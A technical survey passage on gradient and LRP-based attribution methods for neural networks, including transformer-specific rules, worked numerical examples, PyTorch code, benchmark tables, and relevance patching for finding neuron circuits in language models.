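Binder and colleagues instead question the tests. In the removal test where guided backpropagation did well, several LRP variants also clearly beat the gradient methods. For the ResNet-34 with one randomised layer, they used LRP to separate the relevance flowing through the skip connection, which was almost unchanged, from the smaller part flowing through the randomised weights, which changed a lot.

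This answers the randomisation test well, but it does not explain why a cat and a dog in the same picture get the same map from an unaltered network. Removal tests on images with one main object cannot detect that failure. The αβ and z⁺ rules may therefore help to find the regions that a network responds to without showing why it preferred one class to another.

### LRP as a product of modified Jacobians

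Ordinary backpropagation multiplies Jacobians, the matrices of each layer's derivatives. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write LRP in the same way, but replace each derivative with a share of relevance. Their formulation allows any shares that sum to 1 in the linear step, so it covers the αβ and γ rules, which the 2018 framework does not.

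The form makes it possible to bound the attributions. Suppose that we start with a relevance of 1 at the output. Let A be the sum of the positive relevances in a layer and B the total size of the negative ones. In the next layer down, under the αβ rule,

- the positive total is at most (1 + β)·A + β·B
- the negative total is at most β·A + (1 + β)·B

The sum A + B therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2β per layer, whatever the weights are. The published bound is somewhat looser and limits the positive total after t layers to 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ. Under the z⁺ rule, β is 0, so every attribution stays between 0 and 1. With α2β1, the total can triple in each layer, which fits the earlier finding that α1β0 was more stable on a deep network. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices and can be huge.

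The γ rule needs a further condition because its denominator can be zero. For example, with γ = 1 and contributions of 1 and −2, the denominator is 2·1 − 2 = 0. This doesn't matter for a ReLU unit without a bias, because the unit would be inactive, but a positive bias could keep it active. The bound holds if γ is large enough that N is always less than √γ·P.

Binder and colleagues applied the bounds to averages of maps over altered copies of an image. A smaller range of values guarantees that fewer copies are needed. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. They computed two averages from separate sets of 25 to 100 copies and measured the distance between the averages. For the squared gradient, this distance was about 450 to 78,000 times as large as for the z⁺ rule.

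Most of that gap comes from the maps' different scales. Rescaling each average to the same length reduced the ratio to between 2.1 and 5.1. For α2β1, the ratio was then between 0.9 and 2.2. On the Swin-V2-Tiny transformer, the squared gradient was more stable than the γ rule.

Binder and colleagues see the independence from the weights as a form of robustness, and as the reason LRP maps change little when the upper layers are randomised. But a method that discards the signal from the upper layers will also give stable averages, so stability alone is not evidence that a map explains the prediction. Binder and colleagues leave open which method is best overall.

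The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows that removal scores get worse when β is too high or γ is too low. For Swin-V2-Tiny, for example, it gives γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. With γ = 1,000 the rule is very close to z⁺, so the settings that do well in removal tests may also be the most likely to lose information about the class.

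### Backpropagation as a two-player game

*Playing the Network Backward* covers gradients and the αβ family with two games on the network. Play starts at the output unit and moves towards the inputs.

In the game for gradients, the player whose turn it is can stop and receive 0, or continue. A player who continues receives the unit's bias, and play moves to a random unit below, chosen with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent, whose gains count as the first player's losses. When play reaches an input, the payoff is the value of that input. Later payoffs are multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, which cancels the division used to turn the weights into probabilities.

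In the running example, continuing from the output unit is worth

−1 + 2·(½·2 + ½·1) = 2

This is the unit's pre-activation, z. The player continues only if z is positive, so the value of a turn is max(0, z), the output of the ReLU. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the gradient for an input is the expected number of visits to it on the first player's turns minus the expected number on the opponent's turns, with the same multipliers. Here x₁ gets 2·½ = 1, which is the correct value.

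In the game for the αβ rule, a player who moves to a unit receives the logarithm of its contribution, plus a bonus for unpredictable choices scaled by a temperature τ. The best strategy chooses each unit with probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. When τ = 1, play moves from the output unit to h₁ with probability 2/3 and to h₂ with probability 1/3, which are the z⁺ shares. Positive and negative contributions form separate streams, weighted by α and β, and the negative stream passes the turn to the opponent. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that the equilibrium at τ = 1 gives the αβ rule exactly on ReLU networks. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only the case β = 0.

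The game also leads to new rules. Lowering τ to 1/2 makes the probabilities proportional to the squares of the contributions. In the running example, the probabilities become 4/5 and 1/5, and the attributions become (1.6, 0.4). Another new rule makes players avoid routes that are sensitive to noise in the input.

The study tested these variants on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, treating the attention weights as constants. Localisation is the share of the attribution that falls on the object, and pixel flipping is the removal test described earlier. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly:

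| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, 20% (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP with the γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Game with τ = 1 (α2β1) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game with τ = 0.4 and noise avoidance | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

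Each method was tuned for localisation, so the pixel-flipping scores can differ from those in the earlier comparison. The adjusted game localised objects better than every other method, and did so again on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, without further tuning. But it did worse than LRP at pixel flipping and was much less stable than the unadjusted game.

A network may rely on the background, so a map that concentrates on the object can omit evidence the network used. Near the best setting, raising τ from 0.3 to 1 lowered localisation from 0.723 to 0.461 as the maps spread into the surroundings. *Playing the Network Backward* also acknowledges that a network does not determine a unique game. The equilibrium shows which assumptions produce the αβ rule, but this is not an independent reason to adopt them.

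## Transformers: normalisation, attention and gated units

Transformers multiply activations together in nearly every layer, and the framework of Ancona and colleagues does not cover such products. The rules for these products come mostly from LRP. Several treat one factor as a constant in the backward pass, and another halves the signal to each factor.

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer contains attention, which mixes information between tokens, and an MLP, a small fully connected network applied to each token separately. Both add their outputs to the token's vector, and normalisation steps keep the vectors at a steady scale. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its starting vector.

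### Why a product counts twice

DeepLIFT's attributions for the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂) at (2, 2), summed to twice the output. Multiplying either factor, a or b, by the derivative of ab with respect to that factor gives ab, so each factor gets credit for the whole product.

This is a case of a general rule. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs of a function F by k multiplies its output by kᵈ. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives

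Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ = d · F

For ReLU and for linear steps without biases, d is 1 and gradient × input is complete. For a product of two activations, d is 2, so the attributions sum to twice the output. For normalisation, d is 0, so the attributions sum to zero.

The half rule corrects the product by halving the gradient sent to each factor. With secant slopes of 1/2 and 1 at the two ReLUs, the example becomes:

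| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secant slopes, ordinary derivative of the product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Secant slopes, half rule | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The last two rows are both complete but split the output differently. Along the straight input path, a rises from 0 to 1 only in the second half, while b rises from 1 to 2. The credit for x₁ is the average of b during that rise, 1.5. The half rule instead splits the product as if both factors had grown from zero in proportion. Its result here equals the Shapley values, since setting either input to zero removes the whole output. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which brought the half rule to transformers, also draws the connection to Shapley values.

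If the factors have nonzero baselines ā and b̄, the half rule no longer accounts for the change in the product. The exact symmetric split credits a with Δa·(b + b̄)/2 and b with Δb·(a + ā)/2.

### Activation functions

Most language models use GELU or SiLU in place of ReLU. SiLU, also known as Swish, is z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. LRP's ratio f(z)/z is σ(z) for SiLU and Φ(z) for GELU, so it lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's own ratio is unbounded near z = 0 because the sigmoid, unlike SiLU and GELU, does not output 0 there.

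| z | SiLU(z) | Derivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

At z = −2, SiLU's derivative is negative, but the ratio of its output to its input is positive. SiLU falls until z is about −1.28 and then rises, so a small increase at z = −2 lowers the output. Multiplying z by the derivative gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign for an output of −0.24. Multiplying z by the ratio gives the output exactly.

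### Normalisation

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is proportional to the vector's length.

Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, gradient × input attributes 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. These attributions must sum to zero because multiplying the vector by any positive number leaves the output unchanged.

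*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves the corresponding result for LayerNorm, which adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. Gradient × input keeps only the fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total relevance. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, that is about one part in 100,000. Many models normalise the last vector before computing the scores for the next word, so gradient × input on that vector sums to almost zero however high the score is.

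Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. This makes the normalisation linear, and the attributions for the first output above become (0.6, 0). They are complete, but they omit the second entry's effect on the vector's length. Setting that entry to zero shortens the vector and raises the first output from 0.6 to 1.

### Fixed attention weights

For each token j, an attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors vᵢ, one for each token i:

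yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ · vᵢ

The attention weights pᵢⱼ come from scores qᵢⱼ. Each score is the dot product of a query vector from token j and a key vector from token i, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by taking eᵠ for each score q and dividing by the total. A head therefore multiplies activations together twice, once in the scores and once in the average.

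Ali and colleagues measure the error of gradient × input for an attention head. If biases are ignored, multiplying all the token vectors by k multiplies the values by k and the scores by k². Differentiating the head's output yⱼ with respect to k at k = 1 gives yⱼ plus twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. The covariance term is the error, and it is usually nonzero because scores and values come from the same tokens. The paper states the result for centred inputs, an assumption that would make every head's output zero and that the derivation does not need.

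As before, the remedy is to hold part of the computation constant, here the attention weights, which then act as ordinary connection weights between the values and the output. A head with two tokens illustrates the similarity to the rule for SiLU. Suppose the first token's score and value are both z, and the second's are both 0. The first attention weight is σ(z), so the head outputs z·σ(z), which is SiLU. Fixing the attention weights makes the backward factor σ(z), which equals the ratio f(z)/z used in the SiLU rule.

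The drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance, so a token that matters only because it directs attention to another token gets an attribution of zero.

Ali and colleagues tested each rule separately, with ordinary derivatives everywhere else. They started from a text of "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones from most to least relevant. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability:

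| Rules | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Fixed attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Fixed normalisation scale | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. Holding the attention weights fixed helped little on its own, and it lowered the score on IMDB. The two rules together did best on all nine datasets, which included molecules and digits as well as text. With both rules, the attributions summed to nearly the model's output. On the digit classifier, the sums from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

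### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

Achtibat and colleagues object that fixing the attention weights leaves out part of the computation. Their method, AttnLRP, applies the half rule to both products in attention and sends relevance through the softmax as well. If pᵢ is a softmax output with relevance Rᵢ, the score qᵢ receives

qᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

These amounts do not add up to the relevance received. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N when all the scores are zero. Part of its output therefore does not come from the scores, and they attribute that part to a hidden bias.

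In the two-token head at z = 2, the output is 1.76. The half rule gives 0.88 to the value and 0.88 to the attention weight. The softmax rule passes 0.21 of the weight's 0.88 to the score, and the bias keeps the other 0.67, so the value and score together receive 1.09. At z = −2 the output is −0.24, but the value receives −0.12 and the score +0.21, so their total is positive. Both totals are exactly half the gradient × input attribution for SiLU, so the derivative's change of sign carries over to AttnLRP here.

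AttnLRP can attribute an output to any unit in the model, including those in queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues used it to find individual MLP units behind a prediction. For a prompt about where ice bears live, they changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off one unit and activating others. They also report that AttnLRP was more faithful than competing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

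### The proofs and the code

Arras and colleagues prove that all these rules are equivalent to gradient × input on a network with some quantities detached. Let y be the output of a step and s its backward signal, and suppose that y has relevance R = y·s. Square brackets mark detached quantities.

- **Fixed factor.** Write the product as y = [a]·b. The signal to b is a·s, so b's relevance is b·a·s = R. The factor a gets nothing. This covers fixed attention weights.
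- **Half rule.** Write the product as y = ½ab + [½ab]. The signal to a is ½b·s, so its relevance is ½ab·s = R/2. The same holds for b.
- **Normalisation.** With the divisor detached, the step is linear, and the earlier proof for linear layers applies.
- **Softmax.** The derivative of pⱼ with respect to qᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by the signals sⱼ, summing over j and multiplying by qᵢ gives qᵢ·(pᵢsᵢ − pᵢ·Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ). Since Rⱼ = pⱼsⱼ, this is AttnLRP's rule, so the softmax needs no change at all.

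In PyTorch, the rules take a few lines:

```python
def silu(z):                                   # g(z) = f(z)/z
    return z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()

def rms_norm(x, gain, eps=1e-6):               # fixed scale
    scale = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).rsqrt()
    return x * scale.detach() * gain

def half(product):                             # half rule
    return 0.5 * product + 0.5 * product.detach()

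def attend(q, k, v, attnlrp=False):
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / q.shape[-1] ** 0.5
    if attnlrp:
        return half(half(scores).softmax(-1) @ v)
    return scores.softmax(-1).detach() @ v     # fixed attention weights
```

Arras and colleagues found this approach 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP toolbox on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* uses the same kinds of rules to choose which units to change in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models. The next section covers tests of such interventions.

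When the attention weights, scales and activation ratios are all treated as constants, the attribution is again a sum over network paths for the given input. The half rule multiplies each path through a product by half the value of the other activation in that product.

In BERT and GPT-2, a token's starting vector is the sum of a word vector and a vector that encodes its position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing rules for transformers ignore the position encoding, and so violate conservation and lose the relevance of position and structure.

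### A benchmark on subject and verb

Arras and colleagues used the verb-agreement sentences described earlier to compare, on six models, five methods including AttnLRP and a version of LRP that fixes attention weights. They explained the difference between the scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, using only sentences that the model got right. The other methods included ALTI-Logit and the gradient norm. ALTI-Logit also fixes attention weights and normalisation scales, but does not trace the MLPs' contributions back to earlier layers. The gradient norm measures the size of the derivative for each token and ignores its sign.

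Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the most relevant token in the subject. A score of 1 means that the subject always came first:

| Model | AttnLRP | LRP | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.72 | not tested | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.55 | not tested | 0.15 |
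| GPT-2 small | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Both versions of LRP beat gradient × input on every model, often by a wide margin. The rest of the ranking depends on the model family. AttnLRP leads clearly on Llama, but on GPT-2 it does worse than LRP and much worse than ALTI-Logit. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Llama's MLPs have gated units, which GPT-2 and BERT lack, so the treatment of products matters in more places in Llama. But gated units can't fully explain the difference, because AttnLRP also beats LRP on BERT.

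The scores depend on identifying the subject correctly. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in the sentence as the label, even when the verb belonged to another. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

### The order of multiplication

The half rule violates implementation invariance even without any nonlinearity. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24:

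| Computation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The factor that joins last gets half of the total, and the other two share the rest. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each factor in both cases.

The effect also appears in a trained network. You et al. built a digit classifier with attention but no softmax, so that the queries, keys and values could be multiplied in either order. The two versions had the same weights and computed the same function, but the correlation between their AttnLRP attributions was only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering. But the softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding the same number to every score, as a bias shared by all the keys does, leaves the attention weights unchanged but redistributes relevance among the scores.

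You and colleagues also tested which treatment of attention better predicts the effect of removing a token. They masked one token at a time in a BERT classifier, as in the earlier one-feature occlusion experiments, and correlated the changes in output with the attributions. On short film reviews from SST, the correlation was 0.52 with fixed attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Switching to fixed weights helped most in the middle and later layers.

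This favours fixed weights on SST, but removing one token at a time is a limited standard. Removing one factor at a time from the product above gives 24 to each factor, so the attributions add up to three times the output. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

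A modified derivative can also lack properties proved for the true one. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, train transformers to forecast time series and infer which past values cause later ones. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a past value is a direct cause exactly when the squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to that value has a positive average. Their experiments instead use the average size of the LRP relevance, which the theorem does not cover. In simulations, this recovered the true causes about as well as established methods, or better.

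### The detached Jacobian and gated units

If every nonlinear step becomes linear in the backward pass, one matrix per token describes the whole model for a given input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes these matrices for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The normalisation scale and the attention weights are constants, as in the work of Ali and colleagues. The output vector is then

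y = Σᵢ Jᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the starting vector of token i and Jᵢ is its part of the "detached Jacobian". In Llama 3.2 3B, each Jᵢ is a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers.

The sum reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output. The match is close because these models have almost no biases, which would otherwise account for part of the output. The match holds only at the exact input, since a different text changes the attention weights, scales and activation ratios.

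Golden then breaks each matrix into input and output directions and finds that a few dominate. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the leading output directions correspond to words such as "most", which is the model's prediction.

The accuracy confirms that the code handles every nonlinear step, but it does not show that Jᵢ is the right matrix, because many matrices map the same input to the same output. For a single token, the matrix y·xᵀ/(xᵀx) also reproduces y exactly, and it has only one direction whatever the model does. The dominance of a few directions could therefore depend partly on which factors are detached.

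The gated units in these models leave just such a choice. A gated unit such as SwiGLU computes two linear functions of the token's vector, applies SiLU to the first and multiplies the results. Golden detaches the SiLU output, so the second function gets all the credit. The half rule divides the credit equally. For the unit SiLU(x₁)·x₂ at (2, 1), which outputs 1.76, the results are:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
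|---|---|---|---|
| Detached SiLU output | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Half rule, with f(z)/z for SiLU | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Gradient × input | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |

The first two rules are both complete, but only one of them attributes anything to x₁. Detaching x₂ instead would give (1.76, 0), which is also complete, so completeness is not enough to choose between them. In this example, setting either input to zero removes the whole output, which is an argument for the equal split.

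In a real MLP, both functions receive the same token vector, so the two rules give that vector the same total but distribute it differently among its entries. Earlier attention heads and MLPs computed those entries using information from different tokens, so the two rules can also give different attributions to the words of the text.

### Vision transformers

Image models add further steps, such as attention within small windows and layers that merge neighbouring patches. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce these to four kinds of operation, so that a new architecture needs no new rules if it uses only these:

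| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, convolutions, patch merging | γ rule |
| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Fix one factor |
| Normalisation or gating | LayerNorm, softmax | Fix the divisor or gate |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into windows, shifting | None needed |

The motivation was a failure that standard tests miss. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such models, using ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule. They recorded the sum of the attributions as a fraction of the class score, where 1 is complete. They also recorded the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object:

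| Model | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: on the object | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The sums of zero come from normalisation layers with no special rule, as expected from the argument about scale. The maps still look plausible because a map that sums to zero has a highest point. Missing the rule on one layer is enough to make the sum zero, and in a popular model library, normalisation layers can bypass a rule installed on their parent class. The HiLRP code therefore stops with an error if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

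HiLRP avoids the collapse, but on EfficientViT-B1 its maps assign only 13% of the class score to the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation for the steps between tokens, and attribute the missing relevance to the γ rule in the convolutions and in the first layer, which turns pixels into tokens. Their default γ of 0.25 was tuned, and on EfficientViT-B2 the total relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero.

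The ablation by Nishankar and colleagues also compares the two treatments of attention. Keeping the attention weights fixed preserved 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule preserved 0.29. However, the softmax rule located objects better on the standard vision transformer ViT-B. They chose fixed weights because they wanted the map to divide the class score.

Shapley values estimated for image segments provide a reference that does not depend on where the object is. HiLRP's rank correlations with these values were 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28 for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM came close to HiLRP on the first two models, but its correlation fell to 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2.

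## Relevance patching: testing modified gradients against interventions

Removal tests alter the input, but in a language model we can also alter a single internal activation, run the rest of the network and measure how the output changes. An attribution to that activation should predict the change, so we can check it against the measurement, which we can't do with a heatmap. Relevance patching makes the prediction with a modified derivative. On one standard task it predicts far better than the true derivative does, but its advantage is much less certain when the goal is to find all the components responsible for a behaviour.

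### From activation patching to relevance patching

Activation patching uses two prompts with different correct answers, an original and a patch prompt. We run the model on the patch prompt and store its activations. We then run it on the original prompt, overwrite the activation of one component n with the stored value, and record the change in some metric L, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words:

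effect(n) = L(original prompt, with n taken from the patch prompt) − L(original prompt)

The component may be a neuron, an attention head or the output of a whole layer. Unlike a pixel set to an arbitrary grey, the inserted value occurs on a real prompt, but it may not be consistent with the other activations.

Every component needs its own forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, each with a separate activation at every token. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

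estimate(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The estimate uses the derivative on the original prompt. It is gradient × input again, with a hidden activation as the input and its value on the patch prompt as the baseline. Its sign is the opposite of an attribution's because it estimates the effect of moving from the input to the baseline.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep this formula but replace the derivative with the modified one from LRP, which requires no extra computation. They call the result relevance patching (RelP). With the ε-rule and a negligible ε, it equals attribution patching in a ReLU network. In the running example, with (0, 0) as the patch input, both methods correctly predict a change of −2 from patching h₁ and −1 from patching h₂. These sum to −3, but patching both units lowers the output by only 2. Patching one component at a time therefore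 has the same weakness as occluding one feature at a time.

### Eight models and one task

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on indirect object identification, in which the model must name the recipient in a sentence. After "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a book to", the answer is "Tom". The patch prompt swaps the names, so its answer is "Anna". The metric is the difference between the scores of the two names.

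The test used 100 such pairs. It covered attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, which is the running token vector to which each layer adds its output. The table gives the correlations with the measured effects, with attribution patching listed as "gradient":

| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | RelP | Residual stream: gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
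| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
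| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. Gains on attention outputs are small in most models, partly because the gradient already does well there. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62, so its stronger results on small models may not carry over to large ones.

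The gradient may still be informative in some layers of GPT-2 Large despite the correlation of 0.006, because a few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation. Nanda had already found that attribution patching is unreliable at the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which acts as an "extended embedding" of each word. If that layer has the largest effects, errors in it alone could make the correlation very low. RelP agrees much better with activation patching there.

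For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP only holds the normalisation scale constant and replaces the activation function's derivative with f(z)/z. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated units, it also applies the half rule. Attention keeps its ordinary derivative in all eight models, so these results don't support either special treatment of attention.

### Why a less exact derivative can predict better

The derivative gives the best linear approximation of a function for tiny changes. Patching often makes a large change, and then a different slope can approximate the function more closely.

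For example, suppose the earlier vector (3, 4), which has length 5, is normalised, and patching changes its first entry from 3 to −3. The length is still 5, so the first output changes from 0.6 to −0.6, a change of −1.2. The derivative with respect to the first entry is 0.128, which predicts a change of only −0.77. This prediction is too small because slightly reducing the first entry also shortens the vector, which partly offsets the fall in the output. Over the full change, the length drops to 4 and then returns to 5, so no offset remains. Treating the length as fixed gives a slope of 1/5 and the correct prediction of −1.2.

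This advantage can disappear if the patch changes the length. Setting the second entry to 0 raises the first output by 0.4. The derivative predicts a rise of 0.38, while holding the length fixed predicts no change.

For SiLU, the ratio f(z)/z also wins in some cases and loses in others:

| Change in z | Actual change in SiLU | Predicted by the derivative | Predicted by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
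| 2 to 1.9 | −0.109 | −0.109 | −0.088 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −4.36 | −3.52 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

DeepLIFT uses the slope between the original and patch values of z, which the two forward passes already compute. This slope would be exact in every row. But when we patch a single component, the units above it usually move only part of the way towards their values on the patch prompt, so DeepLIFT's slope would be approximate too.

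The modified derivative is therefore not guaranteed to give accurate estimates in general. Like the true derivative, it gives an estimate proportional to the change in the activation, so it can't capture nonlinear effects. Detaching the scales and ratios doesn't change the output on the original prompt, but those quantities have different values on the patch prompt. If there are no biases, the rules make attributions complete for a zero baseline, but with a patch prompt as the baseline, the estimates from the same slopes need not add up to the change in the output.

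The explanation only partly fits the correlations. Patching the residual stream replaces a token's whole vector, which is often a large change, and RelP gained 0.11 to 0.38 there. An attention output is one of many terms in that vector, so replacing it should usually affect the normalisation less, and the gains were small in most models. But an MLP output is also a single term, and MLP outputs had the largest gains in six of the eight models. The unusual role of the first MLP layer may account for this. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not vary the size of the change or test the normalisation and activation rules separately. Either experiment would examine the explanation more directly.

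### Circuits of neurons

Estimated effects can also help to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. To score a circuit C, researchers replace the activations outside it with their averages over a dataset and measure the metric m again:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is its value when all candidate components are set to their averages. A circuit's completeness score is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. Despite its name, this score is unrelated to whether attributions sum to the output.

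Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used both scores to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They built circuits from neurons and from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful. Neurons still looked like a poor unit of analysis, because it took about 1,500 of them to account for half of the behaviour, while about 100 features accounted for most of it.

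In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) closed this gap on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. They treated the activations before an MLP's last weight matrix as its neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had used the entries of its output vector. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced ten-step integrated gradients with RelP, this time with fixed attention weights as well as the half rule.

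One experiment with relevance patching (RelP) ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each token, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores. The modified derivative was used only to rank the neurons, and the scores came from interventions on the original model. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. It also did better when the ranking used a zero baseline instead of patch prompts, but it did not improve circuits made of residual-stream features.

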